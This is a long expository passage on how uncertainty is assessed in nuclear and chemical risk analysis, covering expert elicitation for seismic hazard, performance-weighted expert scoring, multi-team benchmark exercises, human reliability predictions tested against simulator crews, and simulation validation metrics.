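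Otherwise, the facilitator aims for equal weights. Equal weights are justified only if the experts are equally credible and informed, and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. Specialists with the same training and data are not independent, so the committee chose intensive discussion to give everyone the same information. Conventional elicitation keeps experts apart so that they don't influence each other. Hanks and colleagues report that in practice SSHAC participants did not adopt a single view without very good reason, though two of the five people reporting this had helped write the original guidelines.

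The full procedure takes years and many experts. A Level 4 study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed US repository for nuclear waste, took four years and used six three-person teams for earthquake sources and seven individual experts for ground motion. PEGASOS, a study of four Swiss nuclear plants, also took four years. Logic trees in past studies had on the order of 10²⁰ possible combinations of branches. The weights also had different meanings in different studies. The Yucca Mountain experts estimated ground motions directly, so their weights could count as probabilities, whereas the PEGASOS experts weighted models by scientific merit. Analysts nevertheless put both kinds of weight through the same calculation.

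A National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's work and was impressed by the facilitator's role and by two trial workshops on ground motion. It was not sure that experts could assess the views of a whole scientific community, and it thought some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data warranted. It suggested that combining opinions by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula.

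The first doubt has been hard to settle. After the SSHAC process had been in use for twelve years, Hanks and colleagues knew of no agreed measure of whether a study had captured the community's range of views. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) refer instead to the range of "technically defensible interpretations", which at least does not require analysts to guess what absent colleagues would think. By then, the process had also been used in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

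### Thirty site studies compared

If procedure caused much of the Livermore dispute, a standard procedure should make studies more alike. In May 2026 Aldama-Bustos and Douglas published a comparison of thirty site studies, all but one for nuclear facilities. Fourteen of the studies had followed the SSHAC guidelines, ten of them at Level 3 or 4. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas examined three measures of shaking, from very rapid to slow, at rates of occurrence from about once in 475 years to once in 100,000 years, and calculated the spread in four ways.

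| Measure of spread | Definition | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| σhaz | Standard deviation of a lognormal distribution fitted to the percentiles of shaking | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Unc | 100 × log₁₀(84th percentile ÷ 16th percentile) | 30 to 50 |
| R | Mean shaking ÷ median shaking | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| σµ | √(2 ln R ÷ k), where k is the steepness of the hazard curve | 0.3 to 0.6 |

Three of the measures agree closely, but R differs because a few extreme branches can change it a lot. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas therefore consider it a poor measure of uncertainty and prefer σhaz. A regulator who uses means still has reason to track R, because extreme branches were part of the original problem.

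The level of the SSHAC study usually made little difference. Level 3 studies had a slightly wider spread on average than non-SSHAC studies and resembled each other more, but two unusually uncertain studies accounted for much of the scatter in the non-SSHAC group. Geography had a clearer effect, with a generally wider spread in geologically stable regions, where there are fewer earthquakes to learn from. The spread did not grow for rarer shaking, although Aldama-Bustos and Douglas had expected it to.

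Livermore's study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the clearest high outlier, with a σhaz of about 1.2 for two of the three measures of shaking, roughly double the average. These values describe the spread in shaking at a fixed frequency. The spread in frequency at a fixed level of shaking is σhaz multiplied by the steepness k, which was between 1.5 and 3.5 in these studies. If k is 2.5 and the distribution is lognormal, a typical σhaz of 0.5 becomes 1.25, and the mean frequency is about twice the median. Livermore's 1.2 becomes 3, and the mean is about 90 times the median. The Vogtle figures come from the revised estimates that the NRC published in 1994, so Livermore's spread seems to have been unusually wide even after the revision.

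Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that the guidelines may make little difference because regulators hold all nuclear studies to strict requirements and because SSHAC ideas have spread to studies that do not formally follow the guidelines. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the procedure, because sponsors choose the SSHAC level and tend to pay for the higher ones when they expect close scrutiny.

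Repeat studies of the same site are a slightly better guide. At Yucca Mountain, σhaz for slow shaking was about 0.2 in a preliminary study and 0.5 in the later Level 4 study. At the Koeberg plant in South Africa, it was as high as 1.2 in a baseline study and fell close to the usual range in a SSHAC study two years later. Both sites ended up near the average. The new procedure may have corrected two poor estimates, or the later analysts may have known what result was typical.

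Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recommend that analysts routinely report the spread and compare it with other studies, but they warn that the comparison must not override evidence from the site itself. They also stress that there is no "right" level of uncertainty. Such comparisons risk anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a number one has already seen. A profession could settle on a customary spread, and every new study that matched it would seem to confirm it.

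Observations help little at these frequencies. The thirty studies cover only about 20 sites, because several sites appear more than once. If each site had recorded shaking for 50 years, the expected number of once-in-10,000-year events across all the sites would be about 0.1. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, object that nobody has validated the method by objective testing, although governments have relied on it for almost 50 years.

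### Scoring the experts

The experts themselves are easier to test. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two co-workers proposed asking them questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and using the results to decide how much weight each expert gets on the real question. Cooke calls this the Classical Model. Colson and Cooke (2017) explain the scoring in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and test it on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, in which panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 test questions.

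For each question, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The expert then receives two scores.

The first score is for calibration, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy. It is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as bad as the observed one if the expert's percentiles were accurate. On ten questions, an accurate expert should miss about once and would miss five or more times only about once in 600 tries, so an expert who misses five or more gets a score near zero. The full calculation also checks how the true values fall on either side of the medians.

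The second score is for information and rewards narrow ranges. The analyst sets a background range wide enough to cover all the experts' answers and the true value. The expert's percentiles divide it into intervals, and the score is:

information = sum over intervals of p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here p is the probability that the expert gives to an interval and r is the interval's share of the background range. On a background range from 0 to 100, an expert with a median of 50 and a 90% range from 30 to 70 scores about 0.55. Narrowing the 90% range to between 40 and 60 raises the score to about 1.15.

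Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and falls to zero if accuracy is below a threshold. Accuracy dominates the product because it varies much more than the other score. In the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. An expert therefore can't make up for frequent misses by giving narrow ranges.

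Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of experts were statistically accurate. Experts can fail this test through overconfidence, by giving ranges that are too narrow, or by consistently guessing too high or too low.

Panels did much better than their members. In Colson and Cooke's results, an equal-weight average of the experts' distributions passed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level in 32 of the 33 studies. Disagreement among experts widens the average, which partly compensates for their narrow individual ranges. The test is not very demanding with so few questions, but the result is still evidence for keeping rival views in a logic tree.

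Averaging experts' distributions can give a very different result from averaging their percentiles. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 1 to 2 and another's is 9 to 10. Averaging the distributions gives weight to both ranges. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In 18 of the 33 studies, averaging percentiles failed the accuracy test that the equal-weight average of distributions nearly always passed.

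Performance weights do better still when analysts test them on the same questions used to set them, beating equal weights on the product of accuracy and information in all but one study. That test favours performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also used cross-validation. They set the weights with 80% of the questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to about 1.4 under cross-validation.

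Performance weighting had the advantage because its answers were more informative. On new questions, its information score was about twice that of equal weighting, but its accuracy score was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since accuracy scores often vary by orders of magnitude between experts. Someone who wants a useful forecast may accept the loss, but a nuclear regulator has less reason to, because the regulator's main worry is a hazard beyond the top of every expert's range.

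Other researchers have found weaker results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one test question at a time in 14 earlier studies and found that performance weights did better in 9, which could easily be chance. Cooke replies that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly, and the analyst then scores the combined judgment on that same question. The bias is real, and cross-validation with larger groups of questions reduces it. Cooke invented the method he defends, but the count of 26 out of 33 does not depend on his interpretation.

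### Test questions and rare events

A more basic objection is that the test questions may not resemble the real one. Analysts can score a seismologist on recorded shaking from moderate earthquakes, but the regulator wants to know about shaking that a site may experience once in 10,000 years. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts can rarely check the answers that matter, since they turned to experts because they lacked observations. Cross-validation shows only that skill carries over between questions whose answers can be checked.

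Defenders of performance weights can reasonably reply that the test questions come from the experts' own field, and that knowing how well one's ranges match one's knowledge is plausibly a general skill. Equal weighting also assumes that all the experts are equally good, which the test scores contradict. Colson and Cooke add that an analyst can cross-validate each study separately and use equal weights where performance weights do no better. In the worst of their 33 cases, performance weights scored less than half as much as equal weights.

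These replies are stronger for parameters than for models. An expert who has learned to give honest ranges for measurable quantities has shown some awareness of the limits of their knowledge, and that should help them estimate how fast shaking weakens with distance. Choosing between two theories of why earthquakes happen in the middle of a continent is a different task, and a panel can't practise it on similar cases with known answers.

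A SSHAC facilitator tries to represent a scientific community faithfully, so if the whole community is overconfident, a faithful representation will be too. Cooke's method tests experts on questions whose answers can be checked, and can detect this kind of overconfidence on those questions. Neither method can give a weight to a model that nobody on the panel has thought of. Experts can widen their ranges to allow for one, but the test questions only show whether the ranges are wide enough for the kinds of surprise those questions contain.

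## What happens when independent teams model the same plant

Livermore and EPRI would not have discovered how far apart their earthquake estimates were if they had studied different sites. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, at Ispra in Italy, has deliberately set up comparisons between teams, called benchmark exercises. The organisers give several teams the same plant and documents, let them work separately and compare the answers. The comparison can expose choices that analysts make without noticing and would therefore leave out of their own list of uncertainties.

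### Pumps, pipes and tanks

The Ispra centre ran a series of these exercises on nuclear plants in the 1980s. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, one exercise on whole accident sequences extended three others, on system analysis, common-cause failures and human factors.

The common-cause exercise tested the step that mattered most in the two-pump example. Ten teams received the same set of problems about the auxiliary feedwater system at Grohnde, a reactor in West Germany. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), they had to identify, model and quantify the system's dependent failures. Analysts can differ by missing a weakness that two pumps share, choosing different models for it, or using the same model with different shared fractions. The organisers hoped that comparing the answers would eventually lead to procedures that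 everyone could accept.

The centre then had eleven teams each carry out a full risk analysis of an ammonia storage plant. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews the exercise. Most teams searched the process systematically for faults that could cause a release. Four instead took every plausible break in a pipe or component as given and estimated frequencies from historical records and engineering judgement. Results were quite different between the two approaches, and also between teams that used the same one. The organisers then set smaller problems to find out why, and traced many of the differences to the input data and unstated assumptions.

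A successor called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, also analysed an ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from regulators, consultancies and research institutes visited the plant together and shared the answers to their questions. The plant could hold 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia in one tank and 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised ones. It also had a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for trucks.

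Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. Their answers were far apart, so the organisers gave them all the same values for some basic facts, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries per year, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | Highest ÷ lowest, after fixing basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
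| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The pipe estimates converged most because the teams had been making different assumptions about the pipes. For the 10-inch pipe, the assumed length ranged from 10 to 900 metres, and some teams counted only the hours when the pipe was in use. Lauridsen and colleagues blame vague wording and limited contact with the plant's staff, and do not consider these differences a fault of risk analysis in general. Their explanation is fair to analysts who spend months at a plant, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads only the finished report and would have to notice that it covers 10 metres of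 a much longer pipe.

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that fixing the basic facts reduced the spread to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. Their results include two more exceptions. The spread for the ship's arm was still almost three orders of magnitude, and the spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. That team had ranked a tank rupture as the least likely of the eleven accidents, and its new estimate made it the fourth most likely.

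The highest estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that split the event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges wrongly. Failure records existed only for the first cause, so the model was more detailed than the data could support. The team guessed the figures for the other three causes, and these guesses made up most of the total. Without this team, the spread would be about 40. But the team wasn't obviously the one in error, because a truck that moves too early can break the arm.

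The seventh team judged how likely an accident was by counting the independent failures needed to cause it, without estimating frequencies. It ranked a rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while the six other teams had all initially ranked it last. It ranked an accident involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, while four of the other teams ranked it among the most likely. Counting failures ignores how probable each one is, so an accident that needs one extremely rare failure looks more likely than one that needs four common ones.

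The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all its contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. For a ruptured ship's tank, the teams' estimates of how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people in light wind and stable air ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

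Planners use such results to decide where people may build. Under the Dutch rules of the time, the annual chance of death for someone living near an existing plant could be at most 1 in 100,000. Five teams produced comparable maps of this limit, with average radii from 125 to 1,310 metres, so the largest zone had about 110 times the area of the smallest. The radii were closer for the stricter limit of 1 in a million, which applied to new plants, and ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres.

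All six teams' estimates made the plant unacceptable under the Dutch limit. For accidents with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit was 10 people affected, and the teams estimated between 20 and 2,000. However, the organisers had deliberately exaggerated the local population. At a less crowded site, the same hundredfold disagreement could easily have put teams on opposite sides of the limit.

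Lauridsen and colleagues considered parameter, model and completeness uncertainty separately but could measure only parameter uncertainty. They could not isolate the effect of a model's structure because they would have needed to put the same inputs into every model, and the models took different inputs. A failure that one team entered as a single number could be the output of another team's fault tree. They also added their own category, "operational" uncertainty, for the judgements and shortcuts of the people doing the analysis.

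### Reviewing somebody else's analysis

Regulators usually review an analysis that the plant's owner has supplied, which requires a different skill from modelling the plant themselves. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, tested this skill in the BEQUAR exercise. Ten reviewers from nine countries in central and eastern Europe and the Mediterranean acted as government inspectors and examined the same risk analysis of a Hungarian food-processing plant. The plant stored ethanol and sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. The organisers altered some of the data and placed the plant at a fictional site to keep it anonymous.

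The worst sulphur dioxide accident in the analysis was the rupture of a rail tank wagon, which would release 54 tonnes. The analysis gave only one cause, a collision with another wagon. Six of the ten reviewers said that causes were missing, and suggested corrosion, design errors, overheating and a nearby fire. But nine of the ten accepted the accident's likelihood rating, the lowest on the scale, so at least five reviewers accepted the rating despite saying that causes were missing.

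The reviewers were more divided about accidents that the analysts had dismissed. A tank wagon stood at the unloading station for about a month with its heating on, yet the analysts did not treat excess pressure in the wagon as a possible accident. The reviewers rated this decision 2.6 on average, on a scale from 1 (total disagreement) to 4 (total agreement), and two of them disagreed totally. A similar decision about the ethanol tanks scored 2.3.

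Even so, Fabbri and colleagues report that all ten reviewers thought the authorities in their countries would accept the hazard analysis. This is hard to reconcile with the two negative answers they also record. One reviewer objected that the analysis lacked conclusions to guide improvements, and the other that it ignored domino effects, in which one accident sets off another.

The wagon collision frequency shows how a review can miss the structure of a model. The analysis multiplied a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the shunting speed limit by a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking too late. With about 26 wagon movements a year, this gave one rupture in roughly 4 million years. Multiplying the probabilities treats the two errors as independent, although a driver who is going too fast is presumably more likely to brake too late. If speeding always led to late braking, the frequency would be 1,000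 times higher. The organisers asked the reviewers for their own value of each probability, which draws attention to the two numbers and away from the decision to multiply them.

Reviewers also had trouble checking whether the list of hazards was complete, because the analysts did not list the hazards they had considered and rejected. A reviewer then often has to do a new hazard analysis, which Fabbri and colleagues consider unacceptable for a public authority. This plant was simple, and they expect complex ones to need much fuller documentation.

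BEQUAR is still weak evidence about how well audits work. It had only ten reviewers, who answered mostly multiple-choice questions about the hazards. Fabbri and colleagues compared the reviewers with one another and with the original analysis, but they had no list of known errors, so they can't tell what share of errors a reviewer would catch.

### Predicting what operators will do

Risk analysts also have to model people, as would anyone who built a world model to certify an AI system's actions. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that produces human error probabilities. An analyst breaks a task into steps, identifies what could make each step harder, such as stress or poor instruments, and uses tables, formulas or expert judgement to estimate the probability of error.

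Fifteen teams took part in the Ispra centre's human-factors exercise, which its organiser, André Poucet, reported in 1989. They analysed two tasks at a German reactor. The first was a set of routine tests and maintenance, and Boring and colleagues describe how the organisers gradually removed the teams' freedom in analysing it.

At first, the organisers supplied the procedures, a description of the equipment and a video of people doing the work, and let each team choose its own method. The teams divided the work into such different steps that their results were virtually impossible to compare. The organisers then narrowed the analysis to two errors, failing to notice a faulty check valve and leaving venting valves open after a test, and told the teams which methods to use. The teams' probability estimates still varied widely. Finally, the organisers specified one error precisely and supplied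 every part of the analysis except the calculation of its probability. The estimates then varied less, but still considerably.

Most of the choices still left to analysts were about which numbers to look up. In THERP, the main method, analysts select basic error probabilities from tables and combine them. For the same error, some teams used different tables, and others chose different rows of the same table. According to Boring and colleagues, estimates in the exercise often differed by several orders of magnitude even after the organisers had eliminated differences in modelling.

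Poucet found that the most detailed analyses tended to overlook the most important errors, and he suggested that the significant actions got lost among the others. The teams' second task was to predict how operators would diagnose and respond to a loss of grid power when they had about 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators became critically low. The organisers did not restrict the modelling for this task, and the teams again broke the problem down in very different ways and produced very different probabilities.

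### Thirteen teams, fourteen crews

None of these exercises could show which team was closest to the truth, because the organisers did not compare the estimates with what real operators did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes a later study that made this comparison. Fourteen licensed crews responded to simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway, and thirteen teams of analysts tried to predict their performance. The crews did not know what accidents to expect. The assessors finished evaluating the teams' analyses before seeing the crews' results, and the people analysing the crews did not see the predictions.

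Each crew faced a simple and a complex version of two accidents. One was a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. Crews had to work out which steam generator was leaking and isolate it. All fourteen crews managed this in the simple version. In the complex version, some of the radiation readings that crews would normally use to identify the leak had failed, and seven of the fourteen did not complete the task by the study's definition.

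Fourteen crews are enough to test a predicted failure probability for a hard task but not for an easy one. If seven of the fourteen fail, the true probability of failure is very likely between 23% and 77%, so a prediction of 1% would be clearly wrong. If none fail, the true probability could be one in a million, or it could be more than one in ten. Typical PRA estimates for easy tasks are too small to check with any practical number of crews.

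On the hardest tasks, several of the teams' estimates were too optimistic. Some teams had left out the difficulty of diagnosing what was wrong. Others had correctly described many of the problems the crews later experienced but had not raised the probability of failure to match.

Many teams also ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, particularly in the broken-tube accidents. Some got the order right but assigned probabilities within a factor of ten of each other to tasks of very different difficulty. These errors matter because a plant's owner uses the relative size of risks to decide what to fix first, and may do so even when nobody believes the absolute numbers.

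The NRC found that no method consistently produced high estimates. Regulators therefore have little support for assuming, as they often do when screening risks, that a risk must be small if it looks small under a particular method they treat as pessimistic.

Some of the predictions were too pessimistic. The second accident was a total loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Operators can still cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", in which they release water and steam from its cooling circuit and pump in fresh water. Some crews failed to start this before the steam generators boiled dry, but all of them started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had assumed that a crew that had just failed was likely to fail again. They used a rule based on whether the same people follow the same procedures in the same place, which gave too little weight to the new information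 the crew would receive as the accident developed.

The crews in the simulator also varied a great deal, although many of the methods are based on the assumption that well-trained crews with detailed emergency procedures will all behave in much the same way. In the complex loss-of-water accident, two of the three water-level readings for the steam generators were faulty. Some crews watched the levels but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not realise the readings were wrong.

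### Separating the analyst from the method

Only one method in the Halden study was used by more than one team, so a bad prediction could have come from the method or from the people using it. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a US study that tried to separate the two. Nine teams took part, including two for each of four methods. The teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors. They then predicted how four crews would perform in the plant's simulator.

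All four crews failed the hardest task, which followed a loss of cooling water to the reactor's main coolant pumps and their seals. Three of the four failed another difficult task, and none failed the two easier ones. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly, apart from some confusion about which of the two hardest was harder. Two teams using the same method usually produced estimates within about a factor of ten of each other, which was closer than the researchers had expected from the Halden results. Liao and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned from the earlier study, and that plant visits and familiarity with US crews may have helped.

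Many teams still underestimated the hardest task. Four crews are a small sample, but if the true chance of failure were one in two, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. On the easiest task, the teams' estimates varied widely, though they all agreed it was the easiest. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the field has no agreed error probability for good working conditions.

The study attributes much of the difference between teams using the same method to decisions the method left open. Analysts had to choose how finely to divide a task, estimate how long each step would take, and decide whether to allow for operators catching their own mistakes. Some relied heavily on what the instructors told them, which sometimes made the predictions worse. One team misunderstood the definition of a task.

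### Better results on routine errors

The most favourable evidence comes from Barry Kirwan, who published a test of three methods in 1997. He gave 30 experienced analysts, ten for each method, two days to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks whose rates were already known, nearly all from plant operations or simulators. According to Boring and colleagues, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. About 77% of the analysts had estimates with a statistically significant correlation to the recorded rates, and even the least accurate analyst had at least 60% precision.

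This is much better than guessing, and Kirwan's test was larger and cleaner than the Ispra exercise. But the test involved mostly routine and maintenance errors and left out the kind of diagnosis that half the crews at Halden failed to make. "Within a factor of ten" also allows a lot of error, since a factor-of-four difference in one probability was enough to reverse the NRC's decision in the pump-seal example. More than a quarter of the estimates fell outside even that range, and the analysts had a poor idea of how accurate their estimates were.

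Boring and colleagues describe two smaller tests. Maguire (2005) used HEART, one of the methods Kirwan had tested, to predict errors by aircrew and compared the results with US Army records. The predictions were within a factor of ten, although Maguire had to adjust the records because crews rarely report errors that cause no incident. Zimolong (1992) had 48 people run a simulated factory under twelve conditions, and they made errors 2.9% of the time. THERP predicted 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on an adjustment, and a method based on expert ratings predicted 3.7%.

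These overall estimates were very close. But when judges ranked Zimolong's twelve conditions from easiest to hardest, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the real one. They expected the extra workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information had larger effects. The judges were not experts in human reliability, so a professional might have done better. Still, an analyst can get an average right while being wrong about what causes the errors, and would then give poor advice on preventing them.

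### A more structured method

The NRC and EPRI developed a newer method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce the variation between analysts. Its version for accidents that begin inside a plant running at power lists 15 ways a crew can fail. For each one, the analyst follows a decision tree of questions about the conditions, such as whether the instruments are misleading. Each path ends in a probability that a panel of experts has already estimated, so the analyst has to judge the situation but doesn't choose the number.

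Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, gave preliminary results from four teams of NRC and industry analysts, with their own project team as a fifth. The four teams had two days of training and did not see the probabilities at the ends of the paths. On three of the five tasks, the resulting estimates were within about a factor of ten of one another. They differed by a factor of about 100 on the easiest task and about 1,000 on the remaining task, in which operators had to lower the reactor's pressure after a leak.

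The decision trees made it easier to find out why. On one task, all five teams chose the same main way of failing but followed three neighbouring paths through its tree, which was enough to create a tenfold difference. The teams had also written down the probabilities they expected before seeing the calculated results. Those expectations already differed, and on the pressure task they differed for much the same reason as the final results. Giving teams a fixed table of probabilities cannot resolve their disagreements about how the accident would unfold.

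Simulator data from the earlier US study existed for two of the tasks, and all but one of the IDHEAS estimates were consistent with them. This check was easy to pass because only a few crews had attempted those tasks and none had failed, so a wide range of probabilities would have fitted the data. IDHEAS made the analysts' reasoning easier to trace, but the 2016 test does not show that it made their answers much more consistent than those of the better older methods.

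### What agreement can show

Even when there are no accident data to check estimates against, disagreement between teams sets a lower bound on the larger error. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of R, at least one must be wrong by a factor of √R or more, whatever the true value is. The final ASSURANCE estimates for the truck's unloading arm differed by a factor of 14,000, so at least one team was wrong by a factor of about 120 or more.

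Agreement among teams does not put an upper limit on their error, because they may all have made the same mistake. Boring and colleagues therefore criticise the Ispra and chemical exercises for comparing teams only with one another.

Teams may agree because their methods share a source. In the Ispra human-factors exercise, results from THERP overlapped strongly with those from SLIM, a method that turns expert ratings into probabilities. SLIM needs a few tasks with known error rates for calibration, and some teams had taken those rates from THERP.

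Teams may also agree because someone has told them what to assume. The spread of estimates for the 10-inch pipe in ASSURANCE fell from 20,000 to 6 largely because the organisers told everyone to assume the pipe was 10 metres long. It would have fallen just as far if the real pipe had been 900 metres long. Consensus models can produce agreement in the same way.

Teams can disagree even when their numbers are similar. On one IDHEAS task, the five teams' probabilities were fairly close, but they disagreed about how the crew was most likely to fail. An owner might have improved the training after following one team's analysis, but the instruments after following another's.

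Agreement between teams is more informative when they used different data and methods, and when similar predictions have already matched observations. Human reliability analysts have some evidence of this kind for routine errors. For complicated accidents, the simulator studies mostly give reason to distrust a consensus, because many teams underestimated the hardest tasks.

An owner usually commissions only one analysis, so the regulator doesn't see how much other teams' results would have differed. The error range in that analysis is a poor guide to that difference. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early European exercise on system reliability in which the teams' own error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of their estimates.

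## Validation: measuring a simulation's error against experiments

Risk analysts can rarely compare a core damage frequency with actual events, but engineers who simulate flow, heat or stress can often run the experiment they have simulated. Some of the difference between the simulated and measured results can come from the computer's approximate solution of the equations, wrong inputs or the instruments. Engineers have to allow for all of these before they attribute the rest to the model's structure.

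### Numerical error comes first

Suppose a model of a loaded beam, solved exactly, predicts a deflection of 105 where the real beam deflects by 100. An engineer solves it on a coarse mesh, which lowers the answer by 5, so the simulation matches the experiment. The model's structural error is still there, and it will show up when someone refines the mesh. A coarse mesh can also make a sound model look wrong.

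Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, therefore deal with numerical error before comparing anything with data. Their example is a hypersonic wind tunnel. The temperature in the test section must stay at 80 K or above, because colder air can condense and damage the objects under test.

They begin with code verification. This flow is simple enough to have an exact solution, so they can check whether the program's error shrinks at the expected rate as the mesh gets finer. With a second-order method, halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error shrinks at some other rate, the program may contain a mistake. For equations without a known solution, engineers can manufacture one. They choose a formula, work out which extra terms would make it satisfy the equations, and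 run the program with those terms included.

Solution verification then estimates the error in the temperature itself.

| Cells in the mesh | Computed temperature (K) |
|---|---|
| 128 | 85.307 |
| 256 | 85.824 |
| 512 | 85.954 |

The first refinement changed the answer by 0.517 K and the second by 0.130 K, about a quarter as much, as the theory predicts. If every further halving divides the change by four, the remaining changes add up to 0.130 ÷ 3, or about 0.04 K, so the exact solution is very close to 86.0 K. Engineers call this Richardson extrapolation. The result from the 128-cell mesh is therefore about 0.69 K too low, and Roy and Oberkampf multiply this error by a safety factor of 1.25 to get a numerical uncertainty of 0.86 K.

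The calculation works only if the meshes are fine enough for the error to shrink at the expected rate. Roy and Oberkampf consider this extremely difficult to achieve in complex simulations.

### The V&V 20 method

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard for validating simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, V&V 20, which it now calls VVUQ 20. As ASME (2026) describes it, the method measures accuracy for one specified variable at one specified validation point. It uses two quantities:

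comparison error E = simulation − measurement

validation uncertainty u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²)

The three terms under the root are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. The comparison error E is the model's error plus the numerical and input errors, minus the measurement error. Engineers know only how large the last three errors are likely to be, so they estimate the model's error as E, give or take u.

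If the simulation gives 105, the experiment gives 100 and the uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2, then E is 5 and u is √(1 + 4 + 4), or 3. The model's error probably lies between 2 and 8.

What "probably" means here depends on how the uncertainties are defined. V&V 20 uses standard uncertainties, which correspond to standard deviations. If the combined error follows a bell curve, the range from 2 to 8 has about 68% coverage. For about 95%, the engineer has to double the margin to 6, and the range becomes −1 to 11, which includes zero. The result therefore indicates a structural error at the 68% level but doesn't establish one at 95%. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, a margin of 6 guarantees only 75% coverage and a margin of 3 guarantees none.

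The root sum of squares also assumes that the errors are independent and so often partly cancel. Roy and Oberkampf object to combining several numerical errors this way, because a coarse mesh pushes the answer in the same direction every time. They add the sizes of those errors instead. If the engineer in the example treated the numerical uncertainty as a possible bias of 1 and added it to the 2.8 from the other two sources, the margin would grow from 3 to 3.8.

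### The area between two distributions

Many simulations predict a distribution, because real parts and conditions vary. The area validation metric compares that distribution with the measured one. A cumulative distribution function gives, for each value, the fraction of results at or below it. With F for the simulation's function and S for the experiment's, the metric is the area between the two curves:

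d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

When the numbers of simulated and measured results are equal, engineers can calculate the area by hand. They sort both lists, pair the values in order and average the absolute differences. This invented example compares one simulation with two possible sets of measurements.

| | Four results, in order | Average | Area between it and the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 98, 99, 101, 102 | 100 | – |
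| Experiment A | 94, 98, 102, 106 | 100 | (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5 |
| Experiment B | 104, 108, 112, 116 | 110 | (6 + 9 + 11 + 14) ÷ 4 = 10 |

In *Validation of imprecise probability models*, Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg favour the area because it doesn't depend on the analyst's judgement and works even with a single measurement. If both the prediction and the measurement are single numbers, the area is the difference between them.

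Ferson and colleagues also show how to combine measurements made under different conditions. The analyst converts each measurement to its percentile in the distribution predicted for that experiment. If the model is good, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The analyst can then convert all the percentiles back to values under one chosen set of conditions.

### Widening the prediction

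Roy and Oberkampf use the area to widen later predictions. In the wind tunnel, the supply temperature varies randomly from run to run, with a mean of 1,200 K and a standard deviation of 40 K. The effective radius of the test section is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether the layer of slow air along the walls is smooth or turbulent. This uncertainty is epistemic, so they treat the radius as an interval from 0.13 to 0.14 metres, without making any value more likely than another.

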